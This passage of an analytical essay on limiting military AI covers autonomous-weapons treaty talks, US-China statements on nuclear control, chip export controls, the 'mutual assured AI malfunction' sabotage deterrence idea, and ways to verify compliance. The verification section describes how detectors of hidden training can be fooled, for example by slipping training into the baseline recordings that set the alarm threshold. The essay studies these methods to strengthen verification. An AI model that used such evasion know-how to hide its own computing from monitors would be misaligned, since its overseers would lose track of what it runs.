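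A treaty without the United States, Russia, Israel and probably China would mostly restrain states that are not leading in military AI. It might still influence the leaders indirectly, by making some weapons shameful to use or hard to sell. The mine ban is also a limited precedent because mines were an old weapon whose military value everyone knew. Governments asked to give up an autonomous weapon would have to guess how useful it might be in ten years, and frightened governments would probably assume it would be very useful.

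Ukraine was among the states that told the November conference they would support or accept a new protocol, according to RBC-Ukraine. Ukrainian developers are making their drones more autonomous, but they expect a person to keep making the decision to strike. A country at war may accept limits it thinks it can tolerate, particularly if they would also bind its enemy.

### Voluntary promises

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life, to train the people who use it, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to make sure someone can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and prohibits nothing. It covers AI for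 any military purpose, while the CCW talks cover only weapons.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit ended with a document that governments could endorse.

| Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
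| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of them. Of the 85 countries that attended the summit in A Coruña, only 35 signed a list of 20 principles. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible rules but do not want to limit themselves while Russia and China move fast. The principles were not legally binding, so the governments that refused to sign may have feared that they would become expectations, or may just have wanted to avoid associating themselves with restraint.

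The Political Declaration did not prevent the United States, which wrote it, from loosening its own tests. Hegseth's memorandum allows waivers of any test that no statute requires, and the Declaration is a promise to other governments, not a statute. There is no sign that the commitment to test has softened his 30-day target for new models, as one would expect if it had much force. The Pentagon may still test its systems well.

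The United States has also set its own rules in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Some systems are exempt from this review, such as supervised defences against attacks too fast for people to handle, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

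Unusually, this directive applies during development. But it prohibits no weapon outright, and there is no public record of officials using it to reject one. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote in 2022 that many people in the armed forces and the defence industry wrongly believed it banned autonomous weapons. If so, this misunderstanding may have slowed some programmes. A government that relied on this effect could lose it by clarifying the rule, which was one purpose of the 2023 revision.

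In an essay for the Kroc Institute, Quaranto argues that countries unwilling to sign a treaty could at least take voluntary steps, alone or in pairs. Russia cannot veto such steps. So far they have mainly been about caution, which does not necessarily slow a programme down.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The most important agreement between the United States and China on military AI is that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but that statement is too vague to limit anything.

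AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the agreement was easy because neither leader would ever have handed the decision to a machine. It cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. In the United States, the 2025 defence authorisation act already calls for keeping a human in the loop. If this is right, the agreement did not require either country to cancel a programme.

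The promise is also weak evidence of intentions because it is easy to make: almost any nuclear power would say that people control its weapons. The calming words of Baliga and Sjöström's pacifist are uninformative in the same way. The statement may be useful mainly as a joint position on military AI that the two governments could refer to in a crisis.

It also leaves out most of the ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war. A person can keep full control of the decision and still act on a false warning from an AI system that analyses radar data. The General Assembly addressed this more directly in December 2025, when it demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United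 States, Russia, Britain and France voted against.

Three of those four, the United States, Britain and France, had publicly made a very similar commitment in 2022, when they said they would keep people involved in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. They may have disliked other parts of the resolution, which also looked forward to the total elimination of these weapons. The vote shows at least that a government can accept a limit as its own policy and still oppose a resolution that includes it.

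### American and Chinese officials talk

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office, and the Lima statement came from the leaders themselves.

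According to RBC-Ukraine, the United States said that Xi and Donald Trump had since discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met at the Asia-Pacific summit, APEC. This is potentially more significant because it goes beyond nuclear weapons. But it is one side's account of a conversation, and the United States still declined to support a binding treaty.

China's position is unclear. It abstained in October, yet RBC-Ukraine lists it among the states that were willing in November to accept a new protocol. The French analyst Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China risks little by sounding open to a protocol while Russia and the United States are preventing one. An American offer to accept the same limits would test whether China is sincere, but no American government has made one.

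These talks have not led either country to change, delay or cancel any known military AI programme. They could still reduce the danger from existing programmes if officials use them to explain an accident before the other side retaliates.

### The cost of restraint by one side

A state can safely accept some rules, but not others, while its rivals refuse them. Testing and training, for example, mostly protect the army that does them. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system worked largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it. Better testing would have been worthwhile whatever Iraq did, though testing can delay a weapon that soldiers need.

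A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is riskier for a state that accepts it alone. If both sides jam radio links, its remotely controlled drones may fail while the enemy's autonomous ones keep attacking. Its soldiers would die, and the governments that left the landmine treaty had this kind of loss in mind. A rich country with plenty of artillery and aircraft could accept this disadvantage more easily than a small country next to Russia.

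Without rules, two automated forces could start fighting over a malfunction before anyone could intervene. If only one side held back, the danger would shrink somewhat, because a slower force gives people more time to notice a mistake. But the danger would remain, and the side that held back might suffer most if fighting began anyway. For limits to prevent escalation, both rivals must therefore accept them, and there must be some way to check that each complies.

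Treaty drafters can try to protect states that join early from being bound alone, for example by having the treaty take effect only once particular states have ratified it. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 named countries to ratify it and has still not taken effect. Such a rule gives every country on the list a veto, much as the CCW does.

Another method is to let members leave. A state can withdraw from the landmine treaty after six months, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine therefore could not withdraw in 2025 as its neighbours did, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step the text does not provide for. A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons would keep members bound during war, when the rules matter most, but would also make the treaty harder to join for any country that expects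 to be attacked.

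## What chip controls and threats of sabotage do to a rival's progress

A government can refuse to sell chips without its rival's agreement, so export controls avoid the problem of who joins first. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep China from buying, or learning to make, the chips used to train the most capable AI models. A more drastic idea is to threaten to sabotage any AI project that might let one country dominate the rest.

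### From chip to weapon

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, made the official case for the chip controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It claimed that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and design nuclear weapons and missiles.

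Chip controls should slow China's armed forces indirectly, by slowing its AI laboratories. A laboratory with fewer chips must train a smaller model or take longer, and it can run fewer copies of the finished model. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. The armed forces draw on civilian companies, so they too get weaker software or get it later. BIS restricted sales to civilian companies as well because, under military-civil fusion, an exporter often cannot tell where a chip will end up.

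A lapse at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC probably weakened the controls more than smuggling, the best-known way around them. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), smuggling typically involved tens of thousands of chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. TSMC produced about three million dies, the bare silicon inside a chip, for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. RAND judged them equivalent to about a million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit.

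Chinese companies could also use chips they could not buy by renting them through cloud providers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the analyst Dylan Patel described TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud providers. This appeared to be legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity was not an export, since no hardware or software changed hands.

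Stockpiles and better methods also help a rival. Nvidia designed its H800 chip to stay within the 2022 limits, and Chinese companies could buy it until late 2023. DeepSeek reported that it used only 2,048 of them for the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably encouraged such efficiency. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can apply them with far more chips.

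Many weapons need little computing power. A drone that recognises a tank carries a small chip, and a modest cluster can train its software. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a small Nvidia computer in a Russian drone that picks its own targets. Such devices fall far below the limits on sales to China, and this one reached Russia despite sanctions that forbid their sale there. Chip controls should therefore slow large models for planning and intelligence analysis much more than autonomous drones.

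### Four years of changing rules

BIS has had to close gaps almost every year. In October 2023 it changed the measure that had allowed H800 sales and extended licensing to more than 40 countries through which chips might reach China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists the changes BIS made in December 2024, which included controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need for fast access to data. A month later BIS tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers. The Biden administration also introduced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

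Then the United States relaxed one of the main restrictions. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the sales. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) describes the H200 as roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. Sellers could ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as they had shipped to American customers, an American laboratory had to test samples, and buyers had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

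US officials approved far more chips than China accepted. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes House committee records showing licences for over 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". Beijing was steering companies towards Chinese chips. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026), it also reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the H200s, because they had to pass through the United States so that the US government could collect its share of the proceeds.

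Some chips got through. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related products in the quarter to 25 October, while about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and gave no reason.

Two days later, a new rule on remote access took effect. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. This limit would seriously hamper training a leading model but leave plenty of computing power for a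 small military one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. It is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

### How much computing power China has

Two analysts working separately reached nearly the same estimate of China's total computing power. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity, and got the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s. The other estimated how much computing power the country's AI work requires and got 2.8 million, but warned that the estimates might agree by coincidence and both be wrong. If Huawei could turn all its TSMC dies into working chips, that single lapse in chip controls would account for more than a third of the total.

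Estimates of Chinese production are much lower. Epoch AI, a research institute, expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar figure even on the generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips that year. Epoch AI says Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

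SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a more optimistic estimate of Chinese manufacturing, but that estimate is for processor dies. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck, so China could make millions of dies and still lack the memory to finish the chips. If so, the memory controls of December 2024 may now constrain China more than the better-known limits on processors.

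These figures do not show what China would have had without controls. In one attempt to fill this gap, the think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the H200 rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, or about four times the computing power China could produce that year. By keeping most of them out, Beijing gave up a great deal of computing power in the short term.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

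Chinese models trail by much less than Chinese chips do. In January 2026 Epoch AI compared when each country's best models reached the same overall score on a set of tests. It found that China had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The shrinking gap that Abiri described was measured on a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. Users may not notice differences that matter in hard scientific or military work. Neither comparison covers unreleased models or systems built for the armed forces.

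A country short of chips can still have good models, because one training run takes only part of its computing power and because methods spread quickly. American companies also accuse Chinese ones of training on the outputs of American models. A shortage would do more to limit how many people can use a model at once. An army might have an excellent planning assistant at headquarters but not enough computing power to give it to every unit.

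Epoch AI's average shows no clear sign that the controls made Chinese models fall further behind. But China might have caught up by now if it had been free to buy chips.

### Restricted chips in military hands

Before the controls, the Chinese military depended heavily on American chip designs. In 2022, CSET researchers reported identifying 97 AI chips in public military purchase records from 2020, nearly all of them designed by American companies.

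The ban did not stop small purchases. In January 2024 Reuters reported on tenders showing that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which has close ties to the military, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a model. Six chips are useful for research on target recognition but far too few to train a leading language model. Public tenders may also miss most of the computing power the military uses, particularly if it buys services from civilian companies. Some restricted chips got through, but this evidence does not establish how much the controls have slowed the development of any weapon.

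### A slower rival or a slower race

American officials defend chip controls as a way to win. When the remote-access rule came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). In April the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch told the same committee that selling China cutting-edge chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026).

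The controls do not restrain the American military. A wider lead could give the United States time for more careful testing, as some of the race models predict, but only if its leaders choose to use the time that way. Hegseth's January memorandum, which loosened testing, suggests they may not.

The United States could also offer access to chips in return for restraint or for help in monitoring an agreement. So far it has traded access for money, giving up part of its control over the H200 for a quarter of the revenue, with no known Chinese concession on military AI.

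### Whether the controls backfire

Critics say the controls push China to build its own chip industry and confirm its belief that the United States wants to hold it back. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have "clearly accelerated" China's long-standing drive for self-reliance. Huawei's AI chip revenue may reach $12 billion in 2026, at least 60 percent more than in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (2026). Much of that money would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, and Huawei can spend it on developing better chips.

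Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national chip policy to 2014, eight years before the main controls. A captive market gives Chinese companies customers, but they still lack the manufacturing equipment they need. According to CFR, limits on that equipment have kept SMIC, Huawei's main supplier, at an old generation of technology. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

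The H200 episode supports parts of both arguments. Beijing turned away most of the chips it could have had, so selling to China no longer guarantees that China will depend on American technology. For the same reason, even if the critics are right that the 2022 controls pushed China towards self-sufficiency, lifting them now would probably not undo that, and the case for doing so may be weak.

The October 2022 rule named China's military modernisation as its target, so Chinese leaders did not have to infer hostile intent. In December 2024, a day after BIS restricted memory chips, China retaliated by banning sales of gallium and germanium to the United States. Both metals have uses in military electronics. China suspended the ban about a year later. It also promised unspecified countermeasures after the remote-access rule. However, these are trade measures, and China's push for military AI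 began before the controls. There is no public evidence that the controls led China to expand a weapons programme.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Chip controls slow a rival that is behind, while a threat of sabotage would mainly restrain the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls deterrence by threat of sabotage "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI.

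Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assumed that superintelligence could let one country dominate all others. They argued that a state that saw a rival close to building it would sabotage the project rather than wait. Large AI projects are also hard to protect, because they depend on conspicuous data centres and many employees. Each major power can therefore expect others to sabotage its project if it tries to dominate them, which should deter it from trying. They thought the superpowers were already in this position, and advised governments to make it more stable by telling each other how they would respond and by building data centres away from cities. They also opposed a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which they expected rivals to attack.

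Katzke and Futerman (2024) described the same danger a few months earlier in *The Manhattan Trap*. In their account, a state can race without a serious risk of attack only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, cannot find out about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. Successful chip controls would remove the last of these reasons for restraint. If China had no hope of catching up, it would have more reason to sabotage an American project, so the two strategies could work against each other.

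### Detection, thresholds and escalation

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that states cannot reliably tell how far along a rival is. A state that counts chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in methods, and a false alarm could lead it to attack unnecessarily. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to such criticisms later that year that deterrence does not need perfect information, and that spies can learn a good deal from poorly protected laboratories. Their reply seems more convincing for American companies than for a secret Chinese project. Better security would also weaken deterrence, since a state that could fully protect its project would have little to fear from sabotage.

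It is also hard to decide when to act, because AI improves gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear test. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest treating "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without people, as the danger point. They argue that states also tolerated some vagueness in nuclear deterrence, and that governments can clarify their limits by talking. But the automation of research is also gradual, and a government could always claim that people were still in charge.

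Sabotage might also start a war. Proponents of such threats reply that states can begin with limited, covert measures, and that the threat should push rivals towards negotiation before anyone carries it out. Katzke and Futerman worry that limited attacks are tempting because an attacker may think it can contain the response. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller points out that a covert attack may be hard to trace, which makes retaliation a weaker deterrent.

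James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts the assumption behind MAIM. He argues that even a state with artificial general intelligence could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, so the rival would still be safe from invasion. If he is right, states have much less reason to risk war over an AI project. But Mueller notes that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival is about to become invincible could still provoke an attack.

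Nobody has publicly tested MAIM, and the nearest precedents come from nuclear programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack delayed one route to a bomb but led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret effort by another route. An attacked AI project might likewise resume in secret with more money. The threat would also apply only to a few enormous projects, and would do little to slow an army whose drones run on cheap chips and whose software exists in thousands of copies.

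## Whether limits on military AI could be verified

If the talks in Geneva ever produce binding rules on autonomous weapons, each government will want to know whether the others obey them. A drone that needs its operator's permission to fire can have the same frame, camera, processor and warhead as one that does not. The only difference may be in the software, which a technician can change after an inspection. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this the software update problem in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

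How hard verification is depends on what an agreement limits. To enforce a cap on large training runs, states would need to know what happens inside data centres. To enforce a rule that a person must approve each strike, they would need to know what passed between an operator and a weapon, possibly during a battle. A ceiling on armed drones or uncrewed ships would require counting them and telling one type from another. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rated the prospects "very limited" in 2025 and only "limited" after five years of such effort.

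### Enough inspection, but not too much

Rivals usually say they refuse to limit arms because the other side would cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) found this explanation incomplete, because a state could always prove its compliance by opening every base and factory to inspectors. They wanted to know why states seldom do this.

In their model, one state may arm while another monitors it. Inspection must reveal enough that the inspecting state would probably catch cheating, but not so much that it would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned to attack or to arm more effectively. If the only way to check a weapon also shows how to defeat it, there may be no level of inspection that both states can accept.

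The faster a cheat could succeed, the more inspection a deal needs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dispute is worth 100, an arms race would destroy 10 of that, and each side values the next period 1 percent less than the present one. Secret arming uses up 1 per period, and a state that succeeds ends up 40 better off than if it had been caught and punished. Under Coe and Vaynman's formula, if a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, a deal can hold as long as the other side has at least a 22 percent chance of detecting it in that period. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 62 percent. An army that could make its drones autonomous with an overnight update could cheat quickly, so it would need very close watching.

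Coe and Vaynman also found that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is the other secrets inspectors learn. Iraq's Special Security Office, for example, hid weapons programmes from UN inspectors and also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. He obstructed inspections of the office even after he had suspended the programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons.

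Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They set no limits on air forces, because factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers and only intrusive inspections would have shown whether they had. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how depleted its stocks of war material were.

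The United States and the Soviet Union eased the problem in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range land-based missiles. American negotiators dropped their demand to inspect any site at any time and instead proposed a sensor at a single missile factory. The sensor could detect banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. This worked because the two types of missile differed physically, whereas two versions of a drone's software do not.

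### Inspecting a drone

Harack and colleagues think that nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an adversary develop countermeasures. Suppose a government claims its new attack drone cannot fire without a signal from an operator. Foreign inspectors might check this by tracing the wiring between the onboard computer and the weapon, reading the software, and studying the radio link, but they would also learn which frequencies to jam. If they tested the drone's target recognition, they would find out what kind of camouflage fools it.

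Even a successful inspection might not prove that a person decides when a drone fires, because a computer on the ground could send the firing signal instead and the drone would behave the same way. A rule requiring that signal would still have some effect, because the drone would be useless wherever the enemy jammed its link.

Harack and colleagues considered several ways to reduce the amount of inspection needed. A government could show that a drone's processor, memory or power supply is too weak for full autonomy, but this would be hard to prove without revealing the design, and better software could make a weak processor sufficient. Inspectors could approve a particular AI model and later check a digital fingerprint of the model on the drone. The hardware for this does not exist, and Harack and colleagues thought it might take several years to create. Permanently locking one approved model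 into each drone would prevent later changes, but an army at war needs to update its drones when the enemy changes its jamming or disguises.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Large training runs are easier to check because they need thousands of specialised chips. A registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, and inspectors would visit data centres to check the records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does something similar with nuclear material, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's methods with those available for AI.

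*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". Inspection needs no new technology, only inspectors and permission to enter, but it takes a lot of labour and does not show what happens between visits. A registry of chips would also start with gaps, since many have already been sold or smuggled. A state might train a model across many small sites instead of one large one, or use gaming processors, the best of which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

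More basically, counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. Most advanced chips run civilian software, and states do not want arms control to deprive them of valuable civilian uses, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception*. Inspectors therefore have to distinguish permitted from prohibited work on the same machines, rather than simply demand that a data centre stand idle.

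### Records inside the chip

Some AI chips already have security features that could help verify limits on military AI. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its software carries an approved digital signature. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it and can certify which program ran. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think such features could eventually give the clearest view of how a country uses its chips, for example by making each chip log its activity for later analysis.

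However, the owner of a chip can try to tamper with it, and the designer may have hidden something in it. China would have to trust logs from American chips, and the United States would have to trust logs from Chinese ones. Beijing reportedly already feared hidden vulnerabilities in the H200. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, according to Harack and colleagues, so inspectors could examine samples but not the chips in use. New security features would also take years to spread, because companies would have to design them, manufacture the chips, and replace enough of the old ones.

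### Catching hidden training

A verifier could instead ask a laboratory to declare each training run and keep the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. The verifier would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on trusted machines and check that the results matched. This could show that the laboratory trained the model as it claimed, provided that small hardware differences did not spoil the comparison, but it would not rule out undeclared runs.

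Engineers have proposed finding undeclared training runs by measuring the electricity that chips draw, because training and ordinary use produce different patterns. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on a single Nvidia H200 by clamping a sensor around its supply cable and recording 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a program to current recorded while the chip was idle or answering requests, without any examples of training, and the program raised an alarm when the pattern was different.

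Kimpson then tried to hide training in five ways, for example by switching quickly between training and permitted work. For each method, the program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples of hidden training. In the continuous test, which used only the switching method, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These results are impressive, but the set-up favoured the detector. The test used one chip and a small model, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to avoid detection. Other experiments published in 2026 found that such adaptation can make cheating harder to detect. Kimpson reports that two earlier detectors, trained on labelled examples, recognised training with 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but that their detection rates for some unfamiliar disguises fell to 43 percent in one study and as low as 48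 percent in the other. A further test in the second study raised the rate to at least 98 percent.

Kimpson's own detector had a worse weakness. The verifier has to record the permitted work on the operator's chips, and the operator might secretly train a model during the recording. Adding about 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the detector miss every sample of one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. A test run of obvious training would not have exposed the problem, because the detector still caught that.

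Another approach is to monitor the cables that carry data in and out of an AI cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would compute a hash of all the data passing through these cables. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and it reveals nothing useful about the contents. The verifier would keep the hashes and could later ask the operator for the original data behind a random sample of them. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

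The device is designed so that neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything sent to the verifier, and the two would generate random numbers together. Nobody has built it yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would stop people from sending a forbidden model out through the monitored cables, but not from training one. Guards would have to stop people from carrying the model out by hand, which would be demanding at a military site because a model small enough for a drone fits on a memory card.

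Both methods detect computing but not its purpose. An image recognition model trained openly in a data centre could be intended for crop surveys or for a missile. To tell the difference, verifiers would have to examine the model and its training data, perhaps in a data centre that both sides had helped to build but neither controlled.

### Logs of human decisions

A rule requiring human control mostly governs how a weapon is used, so evidence of compliance would have to come from its use. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record what an autonomous weapon's sensors detected, what the operator saw, and what the operator ordered. In the version Harack and colleagues describe, the army would hand over hashes of these records immediately but keep the records themselves. If someone later questioned a strike, the army could release the record, and the hash would show whether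 anyone had altered it. An army could combine the hashes from many weapons each day or week to avoid revealing how many weapons it had.

Such logs could expose a strike that no one approved or an army that rewrote its records afterwards, but not a weapon the army had left out of the system or false information it had logged from the start. A log can also show that an operator pressed a button within two seconds, but not whether he had any real choice. The Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003, for example, were formally in control, but they had learned to trust the system.

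Harack and colleagues think that logging needs no speculative technology, only some changes to how armed forces handle data. The hard part is judging the records without revealing military secrets. No existing computer program can decide whether a strike was lawful, so people would have to judge, and they would learn about the army's equipment and tactics. Waiting several years to review the records would make those secrets less valuable, and the prospect of exposure might still deter some commanders. But a late review would do little to help a country that had already lost a war to an enemy who cheated.

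### Spies, wreckage and whistleblowers

A state can use its own intelligence agencies to monitor a rival without the rival's permission. Satellites can find large data centres and follow the construction of new power supplies. Spies and hackers may learn what happens inside some data centres, though probably not often enough to track all of a rival's computing. Agencies can also examine captured weapons. The Nvidia computer that Ukraine found in a Russian drone showed that the drone had the hardware to pick its own targets. Wreckage would be weaker evidence of a violation if the rule allowed such hardware and limited only its use.

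Whistleblowers can reveal what no sensor would detect, such as an order to switch off the requirement for human approval. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively ready to use because they need little new technology. Their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. The United States discovered much of Iraq's remaining biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family dispute, an event inspectors could not have planned for. A government that punishes dissent, or a small unit whose members trust each other, might keep a secret for years.

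Researchers disagree about how far verification can rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Baker and colleagues count these among six "layers" of verification, any of which could in principle suffice if states developed it fully: the other three are chip features, network taps and sensors. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement should ever rest on personnel alone. Their caution seems right for military programmes, whose staff have already accepted secrecy and can go to prison for breaking it. Combining several sources would still make cheating riskier, since a cheat would have to evade all of them.

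### Small models on drones

Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. The layers cover the largest language models, which armed forces might use for planning and intelligence analysis, but not most of the software that would make a drone autonomous. Kimpson trained a model with 168 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on a single chip, and software that recognises vehicles from the air can be smaller than that.

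| Method | Large training runs | Human role in a strike | Number and type of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and data-centre inspection | Shows where they could happen | No | No |
| Records inside chips | Yes, if the chips are secure | Not with current weapons | No |
| Power sensors and network taps | Promising but unproven at scale | No | No |
| Strike logs | No | Partly, and after the event | No |
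| National intelligence | Shows the largest sites | Occasionally | Ships and aircraft, but not small drones |
| Whistleblowers | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A treaty that regulated only frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, could therefore be verified fairly well and still do nothing about the cheap autonomous drones that worry campaigners most. Lowering the threshold to cover small models would mean monitoring universities, hospitals and gaming computers. Few governments would accept such monitoring, and it probably wouldn't work even if they did.

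Counting drones is not much easier. Small ones come from many workshops, use civilian parts, and fit in a van. Large uncrewed ships, submarines and aircraft would be easier to limit in number because satellites and spies can watch the few sites that build them. Counting would not show how autonomous they are, but negotiators could borrow a rule from the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty of 1979 (SALT II), which counted every missile of a type that had ever been tested with multiple warheads as carrying them. A treaty on autonomy could likewise count every vehicle as autonomous if one of its type had ever attacked without human control in a test. States would then not need to read each other's software, though they might have trouble recognising such a test from outside.

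### Notifications, hotlines and shared tests

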